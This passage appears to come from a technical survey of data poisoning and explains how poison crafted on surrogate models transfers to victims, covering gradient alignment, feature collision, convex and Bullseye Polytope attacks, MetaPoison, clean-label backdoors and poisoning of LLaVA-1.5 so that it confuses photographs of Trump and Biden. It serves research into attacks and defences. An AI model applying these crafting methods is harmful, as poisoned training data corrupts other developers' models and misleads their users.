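$$R = \frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

The third measure, the variability of the loss, concerns the surrogate alone. Imagine training the surrogate many times, each time on a fresh sample $D$ from the same source, and recording its loss $\hat\ell$ at the same attack point. The variability is the variance of those losses:

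$$V = \mathbb{E}_D[\hat\ell^{\,2}] - \mathbb{E}_D[\hat\ell\,]^2$$

If the loss varies a lot between training sets, the peak that the attacker finds on the surrogate may exist only because of the surrogate's training set. The victim is trained on different data and may have no peak there.

An attacker can estimate the variability without access to the victim, but gradient size and alignment require the victim's gradient. Alignment can rank surrogates of different kinds for the same victim, while gradient size and variability can only be meaningfully compared between models that use the same learning algorithm. For example, in one evasion test, a weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients of all the models but was not the most vulnerable.

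### The first test of transfer

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested transfer in 2017, before anyone had proposed these measures for poisoning. One of their two datasets had 4,601 emails, described by the presence or absence of 54 words. The other had 530 ransomware samples and 549 harmless programs, described by 400 yes-or-no features such as changes to the file system. They trained logistic regression, Adaline (an older linear classifier that minimises squared error) and a small neural network.

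The attacker knew the 100 training examples and could add up to 20 poisoned points to them, which made this an easy version of the problem. When the attacker also knew the victim's algorithm and controlled 15% of the spam data, error rose to as much as 30% for the linear classifiers and 25% for the network.

Poison crafted on one linear classifier harmed both about equally. It harmed the network less, but still noticeably. Poison crafted on the network harmed the linear classifiers much less.

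Alignment alone can't explain why transfer differs between the two directions, because the cosine between two gradients at the same point is the same whichever model is the surrogate. Gradient size doesn't seem to explain it either, because the linear classifiers would have to be harder to poison than the network, and on the spam data they were easier. A likelier explanation is that using the network as the surrogate made it hard to find effective poison.

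The same paper includes a small image test that fits this explanation. The researchers added ten poisoned images to 1,000 training images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. Poison crafted on logistic regression raised that model's error from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. Poisoned images crafted on a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters barely differed from the original digits, and they harmed logistic regression no more than random flips did.

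Poison crafted on logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network, but poison crafted on the network itself did not significantly raise its error either. The failed transfer is therefore weak evidence of poor alignment, because ten poisoned images in a thousand may have been too few to have an effect.

### Poisoned digits and faces

The experiments of Demontis and colleagues covered many more pairs of models. The first task was to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, with poison making up as much as 20% of the training set. The surrogates used four learning algorithms:

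- a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes;
- logistic regression;
- a ridge classifier, which fits a linear formula to the labels and penalises large parameters;
- an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can draw curved boundaries.

Each had a weakly and a strongly regularised version, making eight surrogates. The victims were these eight models, two random forests (collections of decision trees that vote), two fully connected networks and a convolutional network. The researchers used no neural networks as surrogates, because they regarded availability attacks on neural networks as an open problem at the time.

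The table shows part of the results. Each number is the victim's average test error in percent with 20% poison.

| Surrogate | Linear SVM, weak reg. | Linear SVM, strong reg. | Logistic, strong reg. | RBF SVM, weak reg. | Network, no reg. | Random forest, unlimited depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, weak | 29 | 6 | 6 | 15 | 12 | 5 |
| Linear SVM, strong | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
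| Logistic, weak | 33 | 7 | 8 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Logistic, strong | 40 | 26 | 26 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| RBF SVM, weak | 37 | 5 | 6 | 42 | 8 | 5 |
| RBF SVM, strong | 15 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| *No poison* | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| *White-box attack* | 34 | 9 | 28 | 37 | – | – |

The same poison can greatly increase one victim's error and barely change another's. Poison crafted on the strongly regularised logistic regression raised the error of the weakly regularised linear SVM from 4% to 40%, but the weakly regularised RBF SVM stayed within one percentage point of its clean error. Both victims were about equally accurate before the attack.

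None of the eight surrogates produced a poisoning attack that raised a random forest's error above 6%. Forests were much more vulnerable to evasion on the same digits, where small changes to the test images raised their error from 2% to between 43% and 54%, about as bad as guessing.

The researchers found a tree that distinguished 8 from 9 by checking whether a single pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attacker can easily cross such a threshold by changing an input, but that doesn't make the forest easy to poison, so a model's vulnerability to evasion is a poor guide to its vulnerability to poisoning.

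The second task was to distinguish photographs of one famous person from those of five others, with 300 training images. The networks did much worse on this task than on the digits. Poison from a logistic regression raised the errors of the two fully connected networks from 16% and 17% to 33% and 34%. Poison from the most harmful surrogate raised the convolutional network's error from 26% to 37%. So flexible models don't always withstand poison from simpler ones. With only 300 images, the networks had not learned the task well even without poison, which may have made them easier to mislead.

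### Which surrogate works best

Simpler surrogates usually produced evasion attacks that transferred better. With a medium-sized change to the digits, attacks crafted on the strongly regularised linear SVM caused an average error of 69% across all victims, compared with 22% for the weakly regularised one. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the smoother and more stable loss of simple models. A surrogate trained on only a fifth of the attacker's data worked about as well if it was strongly regularised.

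For poisoning, the same strongly regularised SVM was the least effective of the eight surrogates on the digits. Its poison produced an average error of 6%, compared with 11% for the weakly regularised version. The RBF SVM showed the same pattern, with 10% for the strongly regularised version and 13% for the weakly regularised one. For logistic regression and ridge, the strongly regularised version did more harm.

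Demontis and colleagues say in their conference slides that the best surrogate for availability poisoning has the same complexity as the victim, which means choosing a similar strength of regularisation. The toy example above suggests why this might matter, since regularisation changes how a given poisoned point affects the victim. Their own explanation is that the loss in poisoning varies little between training samples for most classifiers, so alignment matters more.

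The rule fits the results well when there is little poison. With 5% of the training set poisoned, a surrogate with the same algorithm and regularisation as the victim was the best or tied for best against seven of the eight victims that also served as surrogates. Matching the regularisation alone also helped. Against the weakly regularised linear SVM, a weakly regularised logistic regression surrogate produced an error of 27%, compared with 16% for a strongly regularised one.

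With 20% poison, a surrogate of the victim's own kind produced the most harmful poison for only three of the eight victims. For all six linear victims, whatever their regularisation, the most harmful poison came from a strongly regularised logistic regression or ridge classifier. Demontis and colleagues mention these two surrogates as exceptions to the rule, but at this amount of poison they were the most effective surrogates for most of the victims.

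The significance tests are also mixed. For each algorithm, the researchers counted in how many of the ten random splits one version of the surrogate did more harm than the other. On the digits, the differences were significant for all four algorithms (p < 0.01) but went in opposite directions. On the faces, none was significant. The p-values were 0.75 for the linear SVM and ridge (equivalent to a six-to-four result), 0.21 for logistic regression and 0.11 for the RBF SVM. The researchers suspect that the training sets were too small to show a difference.

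Strongly regularised victims have smaller gradients, which suggests that they are harder to poison. In a separate set of tests, with 5% poison and a white-box attacker, they were significantly harder to poison for all four algorithms on the digits and for three of the four on the faces. The exception was logistic regression (p = 0.10).

However, more poison can shrink this advantage. With 5% poison, a white-box attacker on the digits raised the error to 24% for the weakly regularised logistic regression and 9% for the strongly regularised one. With 20% poison, the errors were 31% and 28%.

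### How well alignment predicts transfer

Demontis and colleagues calculated the gradient alignment for each pair of surrogate and victim and correlated it with two quantities. One was the similarity between the changes the attacker made using the surrogate and those a white-box attacker made. The other was the victim's error under the transferred attack divided by its error under the white-box attack. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

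| Attack and data | Alignment and similarity of the changes | Alignment and share of white-box error |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, digits | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Evasion, Android malware | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Poisoning, digits | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Poisoning, faces | 0.45 | 0.31 |

All of these correlations are statistically significant, which means only that they are unlikely to be zero. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. Alignment accounts for about 83% of the variation in the share of white-box error for evasion on the digits, but only about 10% for poisoning on both datasets. A poisoning attacker who chose surrogates by alignment would do somewhat better than chance, but would often choose badly.

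Part of the weakness may come from dividing total errors, which include errors the victim makes without poisoning. For example, with 10% poisoning on the digits, an attack that had no effect on the strongly regularised linear SVM would still score 4/7, or 0.57, regardless of its gradient alignment.

The derivation also leaves out any harm a poisoned point does before the attacker moves it from its starting position. A point that starts as a copy of an ordinary example with a flipped label, as in the experiments of Muñoz-González and colleagues, can do such harm. That harm may carry over to the victim even if the gradients are badly aligned.

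Another problem is that the straight-line approximation holds only for small changes or for a loss with little curvature. In the toy example, moving the poisoned value from 12 to 22 raises the unregularised learner's loss by 1.5, not the 1 estimated from its gradient. The real attacks often made large changes too. Digits crafted on strongly regularised classifiers were visibly altered, while those crafted on weakly regularised ones looked almost the same as the originals. The attacker also adds many points at once, and each one changes the model on which the others' gradients depend.

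Some transferred attacks beat the white-box attack, which is the clearest sign that the approximation fails. Under the derivation this is impossible, because a cosine can't exceed 1. On the digits, the white-box attack raised the error of the strongly regularised linear SVM to only 9%, while poison from the strongly regularised logistic regression raised it to 26%. On the faces, with 5% poison, the white-box attack on the weakly regularised linear SVM gave an error of 27%, while poison from a ridge surrogate gave 44%.

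Demontis and colleagues believe the white-box search got stuck. If so, its result is a poor baseline for measuring transfer, and it exaggerates how well regularisation protected the SVM on the digits. Under the white-box attack, the weakly regularised SVM had an error of 34% and the strongly regularised one 9%, but the most harmful surrogates raised these errors to 41% and 26%. The strongly regularised version was still safer, but by 15 percentage points rather than 25.

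Even a perfect correlation would be hard for an attacker to use, because calculating alignment requires the victim's gradient, which in poisoning depends on a model that nobody has trained yet. Demontis and colleagues suggest that the attacker first estimate the victim's regularisation, using published methods for inferring a model's training settings, and then build a surrogate to match. This only helps an attacker who can study an earlier version of the victim or a similar model.

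Demontis and colleagues got their poisoning results on two-class problems with at most 500 clean training examples, and their correlations for poisoning involve only the four classical algorithms. Later attacks on deep networks also align gradients, but both gradients are computed on the surrogate. These attacks align the gradient of the training loss on the poison with the gradient of the attacker's objective.

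### Smoothness and similarity in later work

Later research has examined gradient similarity more closely, but for evasion. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* adapts a lower bound on the probability that an altered input fools both models. The derivation above gives a ceiling on the transferred gain, whereas this bound gives a floor. It gets worse as the following term grows:

$$\sqrt{2-2R_{\min}}$$

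Here $R_{\min}$ is the lowest alignment between the two models over the data. The term containing $R_{\min}$ is the distance between the two gradients after scaling both to length 1. It is 0 when they point the same way, 0.89 for the gradients (3, 4) and (1, 0), and 1.41 when they are perpendicular. The bound also depends on the smoothness of both models, which the paper measures by the largest curvature of the loss around an input.

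The researchers believe that training a surrogate on adversarial examples reduces its gradient similarity to the victim because the surrogate learns from data unlike the victim's. To test this, they trained surrogates with four common kinds of data augmentation: blending two images, pasting part of one image into another, blanking out a patch, and softening the labels. All four reduced gradient similarity and made the attacks transfer worse.

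These results partly conflict with the advice to use strongly regularised surrogates for evasion, because the smoothest surrogates did not always transfer best. The researchers got better results by combining a penalty on large input gradients, which smoothed the surrogate, with a training method that kept the surrogate's gradients more similar to those of other models.

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested adversarial training on a larger scale, with eight surrogates and sixteen victims from several families of image classifiers. Half of each group had ordinary training and half had adversarial training. The surrogate's training made a modest difference against victims with ordinary training, which classified 33% of the altered images correctly when the surrogate had ordinary training and 27% when it had adversarial training. Against victims with adversarial training,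 the figures were 48% and 13%.

So a surrogate that shared the victim's training method had a large advantage against adversarially trained victims, but not against ordinary ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features, which gives them a shared weakness.

Choosing a surrogate for poisoning based on these results would be risky. The gradients in this later work describe how a trained model's loss changes with its input, while a poisoning gradient also includes the effect of retraining. The linear SVM shows that this difference can matter a lot, since strong regularisation made it a far better surrogate for evasion but a worse one for poisoning.

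## Surrounding a target example in the feature space of several models

The effect of retraining is easier to predict when the victim's developer freezes a pretrained feature extractor and trains only a new last layer, a linear classifier on the extractor's features. The poison cannot change how the extractor represents an image, so the attacker's problem is to work out where the features of the poisoned images must lie for the last layer to misclassify the target example.

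The attacks are targeted and clean-label. For example, a few slightly altered but correctly labelled photographs of ships might make the victim model classify one particular photograph of a frog as a ship.

### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced the simplest version, called feature collision. The attacker picks a target example $t$, such as a photograph of a fish, and an ordinary image $u$ from the class they want the victim to choose, such as a dog. They then look for a poison $p$ that resembles the dog in its pixels and the fish in its features:

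$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert \phi(x)-\phi(t)\rVert^2 + \mu\,\lVert x-u\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the feature extractor and $\mu$ sets how closely the poison must resemble the original dog. A person sees a dog and labels it correctly, but the poison's features are nearly identical to the fish's. Training moves the last layer's boundary until the poison is on the dog side, and the fish usually ends up there too. The fish is not in the training data, so training does not correct this error.

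Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a network pretrained on ImageNet, with a new last layer trained on 1,800 photographs to tell dogs from fish. They attacked each of 1,099 test images, adding a single poisoned image to the training data each time, and every attack succeeded. The median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%. On average, overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, and the boundary between the two classes rotated by 23 degrees. The attack succeeded just as often when no pixel could change by more than 2 on a scale of 255.

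The attacker needed the victim's exact feature extractor but not its training images. Shafahi and colleagues consider this reasonable because many developers reuse the same few public networks. They also point out that their task made success unusually likely. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image, including the poison.

A later test was much less favourable. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a last layer on top of a frozen ResNet-18 feature extractor, using 2,500 images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The attacker knew the extractor and could alter 1% of the images. The researchers ranked target examples by how consistently clean models classified them correctly throughout training. Feature collision succeeded 28.4% of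 the time on the least consistent examples and 1.2% of the time on the most consistent. This last layer also had about 5,000 weights, so having more weights than training images doesn't guarantee that the attack will succeed.

### Why a collision in one model may not carry over

Two feature extractors can produce the same features for ordinary images but different features for poisoned ones. Suppose model A computes the single feature $x_1 + 20x_2$ and model B computes $x_1 + 20x_3$, where $x_1$ is 1 for a fish and 0 for a dog, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the values of two faint pixels, both 0 in ordinary photographs. Both models give every ordinary dog a feature of 0 and every ordinary fish a feature of 1.

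An attacker with model A raises $x_2$ by 0.05 in a photograph of a dog. The photograph's feature in model A is now 1, the same as a fish's. Its feature in model B is still 0, so for a developer who uses model B, the photograph is just another correctly labelled example of a dog.

The attacker could make the poison collide with the fish in both models by raising both faint pixels. Zhu and colleagues tried this with real networks, searching for a poison that minimized the total distance to the target example across several surrogates. Each surrogate adds hundreds or thousands of numbers for the poison to match, and they found that the search often matches them by drawing the target example into the poison. One of their altered hooks contained almost a whole fish, which a human labeller would notice. They also found that the poison may fail on a new network whose features differ from those of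 every surrogate.

### The convex polytope

Even in a single model, a poison whose features are close to the target example's can fail. Suppose the target's features are at (0, 0) and the poison's are at (0.1, 0). A vertical line at 0.05 separates them, so a classifier can label the poison "ship" and the target "frog". Two poisons at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) are thirty times as far from the target, but any straight line with both of them on one side has the target on that side too.

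Zhu and colleagues turned this into a general result. Let $z_1, \dots, z_k$ be the features of the poisoned images. The following statements are equivalent:

1. Every linear classifier that puts all of $z_1, \dots, z_k$ in one class also puts $\phi(t)$ in that class.
2. The target example's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, $\phi(t) = \sum_j c_j z_j$, where no weight $c_j$ is negative and the weights add up to 1.

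All such weighted averages form a shape called a convex polytope. For two poisons it is the line segment between them, and for three it is usually a triangle.

The useful direction, from the weighted average to the classification, takes one line to prove for two poisons with weights of one half. Let $s(z) = w\cdot z + b$ be the classifier's score for "ship" minus its score for "frog", so that it prefers "ship" when $s$ is positive. Then

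$$s(\phi(t)) = w\cdot\left(\tfrac12 z_1+\tfrac12 z_2\right)+b = \tfrac12\left(w\cdot z_1+b\right)+\tfrac12\left(w\cdot z_2+b\right) = \tfrac12 s(z_1)+\tfrac12 s(z_2)$$

If the classifier labels both poisons "ship", both scores on the right are positive, and so is their average. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the comparison of "ship" with each other class. The average can also be weighted, provided the weights add up to 1. Conversely, if the target example lies outside the polytope, some classifier has a boundary that passes between them.

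The attack looks for poisons that surround the target example in the features of all $m$ surrogates at once:

$$\min_{\{p_j\},\,\{c_{ij}\}} \; \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\lVert \phi_i(t)-\sum_j c_{ij}\,\phi_i(p_j)\big\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi_i(t)\rVert^2}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is surrogate $i$'s feature extractor and $c_{ij}$ is the weight of poison $j$ in that surrogate. Each surrogate's weights must be nonnegative and sum to 1. No pixel may change by more than a fixed amount. Dividing by $\lVert\phi_i(t)\rVert^2$ stops a surrogate with large features from dominating the sum.

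Each surrogate has its own weights because the target example only needs to be inside the polytope, and its position can differ between models. It might lie midway between two poisons in one surrogate and close to one of them in another. Requiring the same weights in every surrogate would rule out many poisons that do surround the target example.

### Why a region tolerates differences better than a point

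Suppose the features lie along a line, with the target example at 0 and two poisons at −3 and 3. In the victim's features, the target example lies 1 unit further left relative to the poisons, at −1. It is still between them, so a linear classifier that labels both poisons "ship" must also label it "ship". With feature collision, both poisons might instead be at 0.1. The same shift would leave the target example 1.1 units from the poisons, with no poison to its left, and the boundary could easily pass between it and them.

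The guarantee will seldom hold exactly in a victim model with a different feature extractor, because real feature spaces have many dimensions. The polytope formed by five poisons has at most four dimensions, while a ResNet-18's feature space has 512, so a shift in almost any direction moves the target example out of the polytope.

Zhu and colleagues therefore also rely on a weaker argument. Suppose the victim still makes the desired mistake if the target example is within some distance $\rho$ of where the attacker wants it. Feature collision then requires the target to be within $\rho$ of a poison, while the polytope attack allows it to be within $\rho$ of any point in the polytope, which is a much larger region. This makes the polytope attack more likely to succeed, but it can still fail if the boundary passes between the polytope and a target example just outside it.

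### Tests on known and unknown architectures

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 by trying to make each victim classify a frog as a ship, and they repeated this for 50 frogs. They trained the feature extractors on 48,000 images and each victim's last layer on another 500, with 50 per class. The attacker had altered five of the ships in this smaller set, which were 1% of its images and 10% of its ships.

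The attacker used 18 surrogates, three from each of six architectures. Six of the eight victims had the same architectures as the surrogates but different random starting parameters. The other two, a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121, had architectures the attacker had not used. The polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more against most victims. Feature collision with the same 18 surrogates succeeded at most half the time against any victim.

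In that test, the surrogates were trained on the same 48,000 images as the victims' extractors, which assumes that the attacker knows a lot about the victims' data. The researchers therefore also trained surrogates on data that shared half or none of its images with the victims' data. Even with no overlap, some attacks transferred to architectures the attacker had not used. They worked better on large networks such as DenseNet-121 than on smaller ones such as MobileNetV2. Zhu and colleagues suspect that large networks fit their training data, including the poison, more closely.

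Dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's neurons, also helped. Developers normally use it during training to reduce overfitting. Here the attacker leaves it on while crafting the poison, so each surrogate behaves like a slightly different network at every step. The poison then has to surround the target example in many variants of each surrogate, but the attacker doesn't have to store them all. In the example Zhu and colleagues plot, dropout clearly brought the polytope closer to the target example in victims' features, and it helped feature collision less.

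### Moving the target example to the centre

The polytope attack's error is zero once the target example is just inside the polytope, so minimizing the error does not move it further in. If the poisons are at −3 and 3 and the target example is at 2.9, a shift of 0.2 toward 3 would put it outside. At 0, it could move by almost 3 in either direction and stay inside.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, fixed this by giving all $k$ poisons the same weight, $1/k$, in every surrogate. The attack then minimises the distance between the target example's features and the plain average of the poisons' features:

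$$\min_{\{p_j\}} \; \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\lVert \phi_i(t)-\frac1k\sum_j \phi_i(p_j)\big\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi_i(t)\rVert^2}$$

Feature collision pulls every poison towards the target example, whereas Bullseye Polytope lets the poisons stay far away as long as their average is close to the target. Aghakhani and colleagues correct Zhu and colleagues, who had described feature collision as their own attack with equal weights.

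Equal weights also save time. In the original attack, most of the computation went into finding the best weights, and making five poisons took about 17 hours, compared with 47 minutes for Bullseye Polytope. Aghakhani and colleagues also tested a version of Bullseye Polytope that averages three random dropout patterns at each step. In the same frog-to-ship test with frozen extractors, they report that its success rate, averaged over the course of the attack, was 7.44 percentage points higher than the original attack's.

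To check that centring was responsible, they compared equal weights with nine sets of fixed but unequal weights. The attack generally succeeded more often when the weights were closer to equal, especially on unfamiliar architectures, so fixing the weights wasn't enough on its own. The weights in the original attack were about as uneven as if only three of the five poisons had contributed.

The improvement nearly disappeared when the surrogates and the victim's extractor shared no training images. Both attacks then succeeded only 20–25% of the time. Centring seems to help with small differences between feature spaces, but not with the larger ones that come from different training data.

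The attacker can extend this idea to several photographs of one object by moving the average of the poisons' features towards the average of the photographs' features. Using five views of a car instead of one raised the attack's success rate on photographs from unused angles by over 16 percentage points, to 49.56%, while still needing only five poisons.

### Testing the premises

The proof assumes a linear last layer, a victim that fits the poisons, and a target example that lies inside the polytope in the victim's features. A small extension shows what happens when the last two hold only partly. Let $r$ be the difference between the target example's features and the average of the poisons' features in the victim. Then

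$$s(\phi(t)) = \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k} s(z_j) + w\cdot r$$

The average on the right measures how well the victim has learned to classify the poisons as ships. The term $w\cdot r$ is the effect of the mismatch between the surrogates' features and the victim's. The attack can succeed despite a mismatch if the victim fits the poisons confidently enough.

For example, suppose each of five poisons has a score of 1 and the mismatch contributes −0.3. The target example's score is 0.7, so the victim classifies it as a ship. If the victim fails to learn one poison, which gets −1 instead, the average drops to 0.6 and the target example scores 0.3, which is still positive. But if the target example were at a point where that poison has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, its score would be −0.6 + 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.5, and the attack would fail. This suggests another reason to prefer equal weights, which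 is that they make the attack depend less on any one poison.

Victim models often failed to learn some of the poisons. Zhu and colleagues had chosen training settings to make the victims overfit, and Aghakhani and colleagues followed them. Even so, with five poisons per attack, the victims classified only 84% of the poisoned ships as ships. They might learn even fewer poisons if a developer stopped training early or regularised more strongly.

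In most failed attacks, Aghakhani and colleagues found clean frog images whose features were very close to those of the target example. These images kept the target example in its own class and sometimes pulled a few poisons into that class too. Increasing the number of poisons from three to ten raised the success rate from 28% to 57.75%. The extra poisons did not surround the target example more accurately, so they probably helped by outnumbering its clean neighbours. Allowing pixel changes larger than a twentieth of the brightness range made little further difference.

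The proof assumes a linear classifier, which is what the developer gets by training only a single new layer. If the developer adds a hidden layer, the boundary can curve, so the classifier could label the points at −3 and 3 "ship" and still label 0 "frog". The attack is then no longer guaranteed to work, although it still might if the boundary is fairly straight near the poisons.

The most doubtful premise is that the victim's features resemble the surrogates'. Aghakhani and colleagues tested it using poisons from a common benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, in which the attacker has just one surrogate, a ResNet-18. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the victim used the same frozen feature extractor as the surrogate. Success fell to 10% when the victim used a ResNet-18 with different parameters, and to 6–9% with four other architectures.

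Knowing the architecture therefore helped very little without the parameters. The remaining 6–10% may include ordinary misclassifications by the victim models. In the same benchmark, a clean-label backdoor attack succeeded only 5% of the time against the known extractor, yet still succeeded 4–7% of the time against the other networks.

Using many surrogates probably explains much of the better transfer in the frog-to-ship tests. With 18 surrogates and a similar limit on pixel changes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 33% of the time on average. The comparison is inexact because the extractors had learned from different data and the benchmark used five times as many images to train the last layer. Six of the eight victims in the frog-to-ship tests also shared an architecture with some of the surrogates.

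### Retraining the feature extractor

A developer may instead fine-tune the whole network, which lets the poison change the features as well as the last layer. This makes the attack harder even for someone who knows the starting parameters. Using a small network trained on CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues made a poisoned frog image whose features nearly matched those of an airplane image, then retrained every layer. The early layers changed so that the poison moved back among the frogs in feature space. The airplane stayed among the airplanes, and the last layer's boundary hardly moved.

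They got around this by blending a faint copy of the target example into 50 poisons made from different images. The network could not find features that separated all of the poisons from the target example, so retraining pulled the target example into the wrong class along with them. The attack, which was still white-box, made the network classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. It succeeded 70% of the time for airplanes that the clean network had classified correctly but with little confidence, compared with 53% for airplanes chosen at random.

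Zhu and colleagues found that surrounding the target example only in the last layer's features almost never worked when all layers were retrained. The attack always failed against ResNet-50, even though some surrogates had that architecture. It worked best against ResNet-18, which the attacker had not used. With a frozen extractor, networks that generalised better were easier to attack. When all layers were retrained, better generalisation seemed to help a network keep the target example in its own class.

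Surrounding the target example in the features of several layers at once raised the attack's success rate above 60% against every victim model whose architecture matched a surrogate's. The attack still largely failed against GoogLeNet, which has a rather different design.

Centring helped more here than it had with frozen extractors. Aghakhani and colleagues report gains of 18.25 percentage points over the original attack, or 26.75 points when they averaged three random dropout patterns per step. But none of the versions they tested transferred to GoogLeNet.

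In these transfer tests, developers fine-tuned a pretrained network in small steps on 500 images, so many of its original features probably survived. An attacker can rely much less on existing features when a network is trained from a random start, and most attacks on such networks use a different method.

### Newer tests and vision-language models

Recent tests of these attacks still rely on small images. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also tested Bullseye Polytope on their frozen ResNet-18, and gave the attacker the victim's exact extractor because using a surrogate severely weakens such attacks. The attack succeeded 94.7% of the time on the easiest target examples and 49.8% on the hardest, so an average over random target examples can hide large differences. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested a new defence against feature collision and Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet,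 again with an extractor that the attacker knew.

Researchers have also used feature collision against vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) attacked LLaVA-1.5, whose developers freeze its image encoder and fine-tune its language model. The team altered photographs of Joe Biden so that their features resembled those of Donald Trump photographs, and paired them with captions that correctly named Biden. After fine-tuning on these pairs, the model mistook new photographs of Trump for Biden. As few as 50 poisoned pairs mixed with 3,500 clean ones could be enough.

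Poison crafted on either of two other vision-language models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, also affected LLaVA-1.5, though less strongly. The polytope proof does not cover this transfer, because the part of LLaVA-1.5 that its developers fine-tune is far from linear. The attack also targeted a whole subject, with many source photographs, instead of a single example. All three models date from 2023, and the result may not carry over to newer models with different encoders.

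Some newer clean-label attacks use backdoors and rely less on matching a surrogate's features. *CBV* (2026) uses image generators to make poisoned images for four vision-language models, and reports that its attack is less sensitive to architectural differences than earlier attacks that used surrogates. *Checkerboard* (2026) computes its trigger from a formula, without a surrogate. The trigger worked 79–85% of the time on three pretrained image networks, including the transformer Swin-T, after every layer was fine-tuned.

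## Imitating the training update in networks trained from scratch

When a developer trains a network from random parameters, the attacker has no fixed features to target with the poison. *MetaPoison* and *Witches' Brew* describe targeted, clean-label attacks that manipulate the training updates instead. The attacker alters correctly labelled images so that training on them also teaches the network the wrong label for the target example.

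### What a random start changes

Training from random parameters gives a different network each time. Two developers with the same data and architecture still start from different random numbers, read the images in a different order and usually apply different random crops and flips. The attacker can't know these random choices in advance, so even an attacker who knows the architecture needs the poison to transfer to a network they haven't seen.

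Feature collision works poorly when the network is trained from scratch. In the tests for *MetaPoison*, dog images altered by feature collision never made a newly trained network classify a target bird as a dog, at any amount of poison tried. But *Witches' Brew* reports that feature collision succeeded 52.5% of the time on a six-layer network and 1.25% on a ResNet-18, while Bullseye Polytope succeeded 78.75% and 3.75% of the time, respectively. The six-layer test allowed pixel changes twice as large, so network depth may not be the only reason for the gap.

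### Simulating two steps of training

In principle, the attacker could trace how each poisoned pixel affects the finished network. On CIFAR-10 that would mean tracing about 100,000 training steps, and only for one random start, which the victim will not share. *MetaPoison* looks just two steps ahead. Let $A(w)$ be the attacker's loss, which is low when a network with parameters $w$ gives the target example the wrong label. Starting from a partly trained surrogate with parameters $w_0$, the attacker computes

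$$w_1 = w_0 - \alpha\,\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}}\cup P,\,w_0), \qquad w_2 = w_1 - \alpha\,\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}}\cup P,\,w_1)$$

$$P \leftarrow P - \beta\,\nabla_P A(w_2)$$

The first line is ordinary training with step size $\alpha$. The second line changes the poison in the direction that would have lowered the attacker's loss after those two steps, with $\beta$ setting the size of the change.

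For example, suppose the surrogate is a single number $w$, currently 0, and its training loss on one poisoned value $x$ is $\tfrac12(w-x)^2$. The attacker wants $w$ to reach 1, so the attacker's loss is $A(w)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2$. With a step size of 0.1, two training steps take $w$ to $0.19x$. If $x$ is 1, the slope of the attacker's loss with respect to $x$ is $(0.19-1)\times 0.19 \approx -0.15$. The slope is negative, so the attacker should raise $x$. They can work this out without training the surrogate to the end.

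Poison crafted on one surrogate is fitted to that network at that point in its training and has little effect on a new one. The attack therefore averages the attacker's loss over 24 surrogates at different stages of training, the first after one pass through the data, the second after two, and so on. After each change to the poison, every surrogate trains for one more pass, and any that reaches the end of training restarts from new random parameters. In an ablation with 100 victims, poison crafted with these restarts succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 51% without them. Simulating more training steps mattered less, since two steps worked about as well as nine, though one was too few.

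The poison changes the network only slightly at each training step. The attacker's loss is measured so that the target example changes label at zero. In one test, crafting the poison lowered the surrogates' average loss after two steps from about 9 to about 4, which was not enough to change the label. But a victim trains on the poison for thousands of steps, and the small changes add up. In one successful attack, the target example drifted from its own class towards the poisons' class as the network's features formed.

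### Success across random starts

The main test used CIFAR-10. The attacker altered images of dogs so that the network would classify a bird as a dog, or images of frogs so that it would classify an airplane as a frog. For each setting, the researchers crafted poison for ten target images and trained six victim networks per target, for a total of 60.

The attack's success rate was between 40% and 90% across the architectures and both pairs of classes when 500 of the 50,000 images were poisoned (a poison budget of 1%). On ResNet20, it was 72% for the birds. Networks trained without poison classified most of the same birds correctly, so the attack didn't succeed just because the birds looked like dogs. The success rate fell most steeply between budgets of 1% and 0.1%.

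These averages don't show how much an individual attack depends on luck. For one target bird, the researchers crafted six sets of 500 poisoned dog images and trained 300 victim networks on each set. Each set fooled roughly half of its victims. The crafting was therefore reliable, but whether a given victim made the mistake depended on chance events in its own training, which an attacker with a single attempt can't control. Success also varied widely between target examples of the same class.

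The poison can work even when the victim trains on only part of it, which helps an attacker who posts images online without knowing which ones a scraper will collect. A random 500 of 5,000 poisoned dog images worked better than 500 crafted as a set. The researchers suggest that having more images to adjust makes effective poison easier to find.

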